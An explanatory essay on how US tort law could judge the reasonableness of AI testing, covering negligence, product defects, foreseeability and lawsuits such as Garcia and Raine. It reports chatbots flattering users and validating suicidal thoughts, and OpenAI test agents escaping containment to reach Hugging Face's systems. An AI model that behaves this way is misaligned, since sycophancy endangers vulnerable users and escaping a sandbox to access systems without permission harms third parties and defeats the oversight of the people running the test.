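# How Tort Law Could Decide What Testing of AI Systems Is Reasonable

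## Negligence and product liability, and where testing enters

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully injured them. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges develop case by case and legislatures amend, and differences between states can decide a lawsuit. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that tort law already covers AI companies, because it gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property.

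Suppose a chatbot tells a delusional user that the delusion is true, and the user comes to harm. Researchers had already described this kind of failure. They call it sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety. But the developer (the company that trained the model or built the product that uses it) had never tested how its chatbot behaves with such users. To argue that it should have, a user who sues (the plaintiff) would normally have to bring one of two established kinds of claim. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and product liability covers defects in things that companies sell.

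### From training to the user

Most of today's chatbots run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that can write, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes how developers first train such a model on very large data sets that contain much of the text on the internet, then improve it with specialized data and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. The developer can then keep the model on its own servers and sell access, publish it for anyone to download, or open it to a few groups before the general public. Often a deployer, the business or professional that uses the system with customers, patients or staff, stands between the developer and the person harmed. Deployers add their own instructions and data, so the system a patient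 encounters may behave differently from the model the developer examined.

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system does or can do, before or after release. The cheapest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer can rerun it on every new version, but it covers only what its writers thought to include. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail. This can reveal failures that nobody had listed, but it seldom shows how often ordinary users would encounter them. In a human trial, researchers observe people using the system, sometimes with a comparison group that does not use it. A trial comes closest to measuring how a chatbot affects a person, but it is slow, expensive and ethically awkward when the feared outcome is suicide. Monitoring after release relies on usage records, complaints and incident reports. It can detect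 harms that build over months of conversation, which a benchmark of single questions would probably miss, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

A lawsuit over "inadequate testing" may therefore concern any of four rather different omissions, with different costs.

### The four elements of negligence

Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and testing bears on each differently.

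Duty is the legal obligation to take care toward people in the plaintiff's position. For example, motorists owe reasonable care to pedestrians, and doctors must meet the prevailing standard of their profession, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Duty depends partly on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated this kind of harm. A developer whose own red team produced the failure will struggle to deny that it was foreseeable. If the developer ran no tests, the plaintiff needs other evidence that the harm was foreseeable, such as published research.

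Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care, and it is the element of negligence where a missing test matters most. The AI policy group Fathom explains that courts consider how likely the harm was, how severe it was, and how burdensome further precautions would have been. Judges sometimes express this weighing as the Hand formula. Testing is one such precaution, so the plaintiff will argue that a few weeks of evaluation would have been a small burden compared with a death, and the developer will argue that no workable test existed or that it had more likely dangers to look for. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, so it is risky to skip an evaluation that competitors routinely run. A developer that did test can still be in breach if it found the problem and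 released the model unchanged.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2019) divides causation into two parts. The plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the breach was the "proximate" cause, which roughly means that the harm was not too remote or freakish a result of it. A missing test injures nobody directly, so the plaintiff has to argue three things, each a guess about what would have happened if the developer had run the test: that it would have exposed the failure, that the developer would then have changed the model, warned people or held the model back, and that this would have prevented the injury.

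Damage means an injury that the law recognizes, such as death, bodily injury or damage to property. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law protects people against purely emotional or economic harm only in narrow circumstances. If a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversation and the child suffers severe distress but no physical injury, the child might have no negligence claim, even if a test would easily have caught the behavior. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person performed them.

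### The three kinds of product defect

Negligence is hard to prove for someone hurt by a factory-made product, because they have to find the careless act in a long production process. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the alternative to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who argued in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) that manufacturers can anticipate hazards and insure against them in a way the public cannot. Courts later developed strict liability for defective products, under which a defendant can be liable without having been careless, and they recognize three kinds of defect.

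A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a weak spot in one bottle out of thousands. The relevant test is to inspect the finished items. This category fits AI poorly because copies of a model are normally identical. The chatbot that endorses one user's delusion is the same one that helps other users with their email.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every copy has it. California courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, the jury asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it asks whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, given the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative. Evaluations supply much of the evidence for the second test, such as how often the model fails and whether a modified version fails less. The label "strict liability"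 can mislead when applied to design defects. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that the American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of the law guide judges, moved design defects to a risk-utility standard in 1998, and that this standard resembles negligence more than strict liability.

A seller can be liable for failure to warn if it does not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. Much of what a seller knows comes from testing. "Should have known" also covers risks that a reasonable test would have revealed, so a developer cannot avoid liability simply by not testing.

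Ramakrishnan observes that product liability focuses more on the finished product than on the procedures behind it. Testing is one of those procedures, so failure to test can itself be the fault alleged in a negligence claim, whereas in a design-defect claim the plaintiff still has to show that something was wrong with the chatbot itself.

### Is a chatbot a product? *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

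Product liability applies only if the AI system counts as a product, which is unsettled. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, plus other items whose distribution and use are sufficiently analogous. It excludes services, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. A defendant could therefore argue that a chatbot is not a product because it is intangible, tailors itself to each user and delivers words. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved the question even for software in general.

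The leading decision on chatbots came from a federal court applying Florida law. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. He became attached to one modeled on a *Game of Thrones* heroine, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built a chatbot model named LaMDA.

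Garcia's allegations raised an issue similar to that of the user with the delusion. She alleged that Google had declined to release LaMDA publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. The warning drew on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

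In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they make up a plausible claim. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed, including product liability, negligence and failure to warn.

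Conway treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and had characters imitate human mannerisms. She also complained about its content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

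That line is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to sycophancy, which developers produce through training and which appears only in what the model writes. A plaintiff would call sycophancy a design choice, a defendant would call it expression, and both could quote the ruling in support.

The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent Sewell's suicide because they had no special relationship with him. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for a duty based on the company's control over its app. But she found a duty because Florida law requires anyone whose conduct creates a generalized and foreseeable risk to others to lessen that risk or take precautions, if they can control it. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the risks, and they had released the app anyway. Conway did not decide whether reasonable care required any particular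 test.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, but the defendants could raise the defense again on a fuller record.

A claim for aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Conway let such a claim against Google go forward partly because Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway could not yet consider evidence of any corrective measures that Google or Character.AI took after 2021. A record of tests and fixes could have helped the defense and might have changed the outcome.

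No jury saw such a record. Conway refused in July 2025 to certify the ruling for an early appeal, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The companies also agreed to settle related suits from Colorado, New York and Texas. *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's reading of Florida law at the pleading stage, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

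Defendants still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. Google argued in a California suit in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuited to product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), and OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product. The American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI that will address whether AI is a product and what role testing and monitoring play in reasonable care. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a law firm's account of an interview with the project's lead drafter, suggests that courts will have to rule on these questions long before the final volume appears.

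### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The judge rules on questions of law, most importantly whether the defendant owed a duty, and can end the case before trial at two points. The first is a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California), which the judge decides by looking only at the complaint. If the case continues, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, which reveals the developer's test results or their absence. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if the evidence would not allow a reasonable jury to find for the plaintiff. Otherwise, the jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care, whether its failure to do so caused the harm, and how much it must pay.

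Two California social media cases show how this division can decide which claims survive. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young user blamed several platforms for addiction and depression. The judge held that social media platforms are services and dismissed all four product claims, considering negligence more adaptable to new technology. The negligence claim went to trial, and in March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. In *Neville v. Snap*, over the deaths of minors who bought fentanyl through Snapchat, another court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. SCOCAblog agrees with the second court. But the *K.G.M.* verdict may be the more useful precedent for testing, because it shows that a plaintiff can lose the product claims and still have a jury judge a company's design decisions.

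Ramakrishnan expects that a plaintiff suing over a chatbot that encouraged suicide could usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but that the expense and uncertainty of doing so would lower settlements and deter some people from suing. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule, which would let the jury infer a lack of reasonable care from a model's behavior alone if that behavior was clearly flawed. The developer would then have a strong reason to produce its testing records.

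Fathom doubts that juries are suited to judging whether testing was reasonable. Jurors without technical training may have to decide, years later, whether a company chose sensible evaluations when the field was new, and by then the verdict may give other companies little guidance. Van der Merwe and colleagues see an advantage in using juries, because a jury can judge each case on its facts when a regulator's rules have fallen behind the technology. They also note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, so verdicts on what testing was reasonable may be slow to accumulate.

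## What current lawsuits say about AI testing

With few verdicts so far, complaints are the best guide to what plaintiffs think a developer should have tested. In most of them, plaintiffs accuse OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of testing its GPT-4o model too little before releasing it in May 2024. In a newer group of lawsuits, plaintiffs blame the company for how it tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating entered the systems of the company Hugging Face without permission. No court appears to have weighed the evidence in any of these cases yet, so the plaintiffs' accounts of OpenAI's testing are still only allegations.

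### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the one-week safety review

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him practical help in acting on them. The parents claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

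The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet the new date, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. If OpenAI had planned months of evaluation, that plan would be useful evidence of how much testing the company thought the model needed.

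The Raines base this account on press reports and remarks by people who worked at OpenAI. They quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. They also cite William Saunders, a former research engineer, who described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Their third source is OpenAI's preparedness team, which reportedly conceded that the GPT-4o process was "squeezed". OpenAI holds the documents that would confirm or contradict these claims.

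The argument also has a gap, because the preparedness team evaluates catastrophic risks, and it is far from obvious that in a few more weeks it would have tested conversations with a suicidal teenager. To connect the shortened schedule to Adam's death, the Raines will probably have to show which tests OpenAI dropped and that at least one concerned users in distress.

The Raines make a more specific criticism of the kind of testing OpenAI did. They rely on the system card that OpenAI published in August 2025 for a later model, GPT-5. A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and known limits. The Raines infer from GPT-5's card that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o with single prompts, where a tester asked one harmful question and recorded the answer. GPT-4o passed 100 percent of these tests in the category for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5 percent when OpenAI tested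 it in conversations of several turns. The Raines argue that OpenAI had built GPT-4o to keep people in long conversations but left such conversations out of its original tests.

The two scores come from different tests, and the conversations may have included harder questions as well as more questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. The Raines are also inferring what OpenAI did in 2024 from a document about another model. Still, a jury could probably find this allegation more useful than the one about the one-week schedule, because it includes a particular test and its result. OpenAI can reply that running such a test in 2025 does not prove that a reasonable developer would have run it in May 2024.

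On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had learned over time that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long ones. The Raines argue that OpenAI either discovered this weakness in its shortened testing and released the model anyway, or discovered it in the following months and kept the model on the market. If OpenAI found out only later, the stronger claim may be that it failed to warn users or fix the model once it knew, regardless of what it had tested before launch.

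The *First Amended Complaint* also blames haste for a conflict in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The Raines say the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify what they meant. They argue that safety teams with enough time would have run scenarios that exposed the conflict. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline while he was using ChatGPT but never stopped a conversation, which is a complaint about monitoring after release.

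OpenAI could defend the review as thorough by the standards of the time. Both sides could be partly right, since a company could do all the testing that was customary in the field in 2024, finish it in a week, and still never test a long conversation. The dispute would then be about whether the customary tests were good enough.

The Raines also quote an interview Altman gave on the day Adam died, in which he said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low." On that view, public release is part of the testing, so a short review beforehand is less of a problem. Release is a reasonable way to find failures that developers would not think to test for, but the stakes were not low for every user, and users had not agreed to be part of a test.

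### The coordinated California cases

Other plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short. Allan Brooks, in an *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), alleges that a sycophantic ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis although he had never been mentally ill. He calls his injuries the foreseeable result of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing." Those injuries were financial, reputational and emotional. Negligence law covers such injuries only narrowly, so a court might dismiss his negligence claim without considering the testing. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. The repetition adds little weight to the allegation, since these plaintiffs seem to rely on much the same public reports as the Raines.

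California lets one judge handle similar lawsuits from different counties. The ChatGPT suits are coordinated this way in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination on February 3, 2026, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases, including those of Raine and Brooks. The petition covered eight cases, all of which allege that OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails." Two of the organizations behind the petition, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, had earlier brought the *Garcia* case against Character.AI.

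OpenAI supported coordinating the cases. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. They may have been concerned about delay, since the Raines had sued first, but Murphy's order does not give their reasons. Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. During the stay, the parties could not file motions to force the release of documents or continue a challenge to the complaints, but they still had to discuss outstanding evidence requests in good faith.

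Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the Judicial Council then ordered the coordination and placed the cases in San Francisco, where the shared question is whether GPT-4o was defective. With one judge in charge, a ruling on the one-week allegation could apply to every plaintiff who makes it. That avoids much duplicated work, but one bad ruling could damage all of the cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more suits from October 2026 that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect will be added to the group.

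There seems to be no later ruling on whether the testing allegations are legally sufficient, and no trial date. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided whether an AI developer tested enough. The closest verdict is still the one against Meta and YouTube in *K.G.M.*, which concerned the design of social media, not the testing of an AI model.

### The Florida State University shooting

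A Florida case raises a harder problem because the ChatGPT user is accused of harming others. A woman sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion yet.

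OpenAI's argument is about what it knew of one man, but an argument about testing would not depend on that. A developer can check before release how its chatbot responds to a person who describes plans for violence, even if it knows nothing about a particular user. OpenAI is in a strong position if the judge treats the case as one about an unpredictable crime, but the company's tests become relevant if the judge treats it as one about how ChatGPT predictably behaves with such users.

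Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California suit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous. OpenAI responded that it had continued to improve ChatGPT's training to recognize distress, calm conversations and direct people to help. The suit mainly concerns whether OpenAI acted on what it had learned about a user, so the plaintiff could win without proving that OpenAI had left out any test before release.

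### What the state attorneys general allege

State attorneys general have also sued, starting with Florida's in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims against five OpenAI entities and Altman, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court order changing OpenAI's conduct. Unlike injured users who sue, the Florida Attorney General's Office relies in its complaint on its authority to enforce the state's consumer protection statute and common-law claims in the public interest.

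On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also accuse it of rushing from one model release to the next "with insufficient safety testing" even though whistleblowers had pointed out the dangers. OpenAI responded that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

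The Raines' negligence claims treat the failure to test as the careless act. In the states' deception suits, the wrong is what the company told the public, and the missing test helps show that it had no good basis for saying it. A state may therefore have an easier case than a bereaved family, because it can argue that the promise of safety was misleading without having to prove that one more evaluation would have saved anyone.

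The remedy also differs. A jury that awards damages makes a company pay for past carelessness but does not specify what testing it must do in future. In a state's suit, a judge could in principle order OpenAI to run particular evaluations before its next release. Florida's attorney general has already asked for far more. In September, he asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Nine state courts are now considering similar claims, so judges could easily reach different conclusions about the same tests.

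### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped an environment that the company had meant to isolate and gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and called the event "unprecedented". According to KQED, the company said that several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. On July 20, OpenAI had disclosed that it paused another unreleased model after a separate escape from a test environment.

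The victim was a company that had no part in the test. At least in the case of the unreleased model, OpenAI had not sold anyone a defective product. The reported harm was unauthorized access and the work of dealing with it, with no bodily injury. An ordinary negligence or product liability claim would fit these facts badly, which may be why the lawsuits so far rely mostly on other law.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29 over the Hugging Face hack. LASST alleges that roughly 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Like the Raines, LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law. It argues that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful because it violated California's computer access and fraud statutes. Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law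 only if they have lost money or property, which is presumably why LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the hack.

According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off its agents' cyber guardrails for the test and gave them tasks they could not solve in the intended way. It also alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one strongly suspects.

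That state of mind could be hard to prove. The law is unsettled on whether software can "know" anything, and OpenAI's staff may have believed the test environment was secure. California law already prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but that does not prove what any employee knew. LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorized access to computers. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this would lead the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

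Iowa is the only one of the eight states with a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. The reasoning behind that count is probably similar to that in a letter the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent to OpenAI in August on behalf of a group of states. The states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure and isolated. This accusation is much simpler than LASST's because it relies only on the claim that a careful company checks that a test environment is secure before putting something dangerous in it, and needs no theory about what an agent or an executive knew.

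California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta considers OpenAI a public nuisance because its practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as safety. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the state is seeking civil penalties.

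Bonta's central allegation, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them, with too little supervision, in an environment that was "flawed and exploitable." Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the state may have sued without seeing the records that would show how OpenAI designed the test and who supervised it.

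The scale of the problem is unclear. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents involving a "loss of control," but Bot Mutiny notes that the press report with this figure does not explain what the incidents were. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the allegation as agents escaping containment more than 80 times. An agent that leaves its test environment and does nothing further is much less serious than one that breaks into another company, so a court will want to know how many incidents of each kind there were.

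OpenAI replies that California is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. The claim that other labs have the same problem has some support, because CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic also disclosed unsanctioned actions by their systems during cybersecurity tests.

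As a legal defense, though, this could backfire. If other careful companies could not contain their agents either, OpenAI's precautions look more reasonable. But if every major lab had recognized the danger before July, OpenAI would find it hard to call the escape unforeseeable. Bonta could also argue that the whole industry habitually took too little care. Johnson mentions testimony to Congress from evaluation groups such as METR that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

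### Enough testing and safe testing

The Raines and California are asking courts to enforce two different standards. The Raines want evaluations long and realistic enough to find, before release, the failures that would hurt users. California, Iowa and LASST want developers to isolate and supervise their tests and have a reliable way to stop them, so that nobody outside the experiment gets hurt. A developer owes thorough testing mainly to its future users, but it would owe safe testing to any stranger whose computers an agent might reach, even if the company never released the model.

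The evidence differs too. The Raines have to reconstruct what a longer review would have found and how OpenAI would have responded. Plaintiffs in the Hugging Face cases don't have to reconstruct the results of a test that nobody ran, because the test itself led to the intrusion. They still have to show what proper containment would have looked like and that OpenAI could have provided it.

For most chatbot failures, a developer can meet both standards fairly easily. Testers can check whether a model encourages suicidal thoughts over fifty messages by having another program play the user, which puts no member of the public at risk if the model does badly. The standards conflict more for agents with dangerous skills. A developer testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack may have good reason to remove its guardrails, because otherwise the test might measure the guardrails rather than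 the model's ability. LASST treats removing them as part of the wrongdoing, but a court that agreed without qualification would be condemning a common-sense way to measure a dangerous ability.

A better rule would probably judge the guardrails and the container together, so that a developer could remove the guardrails only if it had made sure the container was secure. The containment a test needs would then depend on what the developer suspects the model can do. This would put OpenAI in an awkward position over the Hugging Face test, because the reason to run a cybersecurity evaluation on a powerful model is the suspicion that it may be good at breaking into computers.

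## How courts decide that a failure was foreseeable

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable often depends on how much detail a court uses to describe it, and courts have no fixed rule about how much to use. California's attorney general calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable," and OpenAI could reply that nobody could have predicted how it would happen. Both could be right, because they would be describing the attack in different amounts of detail. A developer may suspect that a model is good at breaking into computers without expecting it to break into Hugging Face.

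### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Foreseeability comes up three times in a negligence case. The first is when the judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), in which a railroad guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured a bystander some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nobody could have predicted that the guard's act would endanger her. A dissenting judge argued that everyone owes a duty to everyone else, and that juries should deal with highly unusual harms later, under proximate cause.

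Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, but courts in most states still do, and many treat it as the most important factor (Abungu, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, 2026). The difference matters to plaintiffs because a ruling of no duty ends the case before a jury hears anything about testing.

At the breach stage, the jury weighs the foreseeable harm against the burden of preventing it, so a more likely or more serious harm calls for more testing. The plaintiff does not have to show that the exact injury was foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risk. By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly skips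 a test of how its chatbot treats suicidal users is in breach whether or not a user dies. However, nobody can sue until someone is hurt.

To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. A defendant can win if its carelessness led to an unexpected type of injury, caused harm through an unexpected chain of events, or hurt someone outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to test whether its hospital software leaks patients' records, and the software then delays an urgent operation and the patient dies. A jury could find that the death was not a proximate result of the developer's carelessness, because that carelessness concerned privacy. A plaintiff therefore has to identify a missing test that was meant to catch roughly the kind of harm that occurred.

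### One death described three ways

Abungu imagines a hospital that uses an autonomous AI agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a critically ill cardiac patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies.

The developer would describe this death as narrowly as possible. In Abungu's version, the developer argues that the mistake came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and this hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it. The death was probably unforeseeable under that description, but nearly every accident is unforeseeable if the defendant describes it in enough detail.

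A less detailed description is that a scheduling agent gave a cardiac patient the wrong priority. A company that sells such an agent to hospitals could hardly say it had never thought of this, because ranking patients is the agent's job. The company could also test for the problem by giving the agent invented waiting lists and asking doctors to check the order.

The family's lawyers might prefer to say only that an AI agent malfunctioned and someone was physically hurt. A failure described that broadly is foreseeable for almost any agent that controls something dangerous. But the description is a poor guide to testing, because it doesn't specify which malfunction the developer should have looked for.

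The broadest description may be enough for duty, where the court decides only whether the developer had to take care at all. For breach, it seems best to describe the failure as a wrong priority for a cardiac patient, which is specific enough to suggest a test and general enough for a developer to have thought of in advance. In practice, judges are less consistent. Cardi surveyed every US jurisdiction and found that most courts consider the plaintiff's particular injury or risk even when deciding duty, while only a handful consistently consider a general range of harm. Judge Conway took the general approach in *Garcia* because Florida law required her to decide only whether the defendants had created a "generalized and foreseeable risk."

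### Whether developers can plead unpredictability

A developer might argue more broadly that nobody can predict what a large neural network will do, so its failures are unforeseeable in general. Abungu replies that developers chose to build their systems that way. Engineers define a problem by deciding what to leave out of it, as when the designer of a coffee machine ignores where the beans come from. AI developers choose networks with billions of interacting parameters because they perform better than simpler models that people can inspect, such as decision trees. They also choose to train agents by reinforcement learning, specifying a reward and letting the agent work out how to earn it. Abungu concludes that this unpredictability should not excuse developers from liability, because they accepted it in exchange for performance.

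One objection is that such complex systems are unpredictable by nature. Abungu answers that developers could still have reduced the problem by giving predictability more weight. Developers can also point to their spending on research into how their models work, but Abungu considers this an attempt to repair a problem they had treated as secondary. Using the same methods as the rest of the industry does not help developers much either, because courts can find an entire industry's customs careless.

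Abungu's argument is more convincing when the developer had a real alternative to an opaque system. A hospital could schedule operations with a transparent, rule-based program, so using an opaque agent instead needs some justification. But no decision tree can hold a conversation, so a chatbot's developer could have avoided opacity only by not building the chatbot. Even without an alternative, a developer that cannot predict its system's behavior from the design has to find out by trying it, so opacity is a reason to test more.

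Abungu proposes a reform in three parts, limited to cases in which an autonomous agent causes personal injury and the victim sues its developer:

- Courts would keep the existing rules where they already favor plaintiffs, as in Oregon, where judges in effect presume that harm was foreseeable when they decide duty.
- Elsewhere, judges would stop examining the detailed facts when deciding duty. They would treat any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the developer's agent as foreseeable. (Misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what people intended.) In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it, only extraordinary reasons such as national security would do.
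- Juries would still examine the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause.

The reform would matter most in a state like New York, where judges look closely at the facts before recognizing a duty. Abungu thinks the hospital agent's developer could win there at summary judgment by arguing that the failure was too unusual to anticipate. Under the reform, the family's case would reach the jury, and the developer would have to defend how it designed and tested the agent.

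Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing negligence law can largely handle harm caused by AI. The law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and everyone knows that AI systems make errors. Herbosch adds that existing systems perform specific tasks, so their likely harms, such as a wrong analysis or a car crash, are easy to identify. This is true of a diagnostic tool but much less so of the general-purpose agents now in use. Herbosch accepts that a future system with human-like general abilities might behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unforeseeable.

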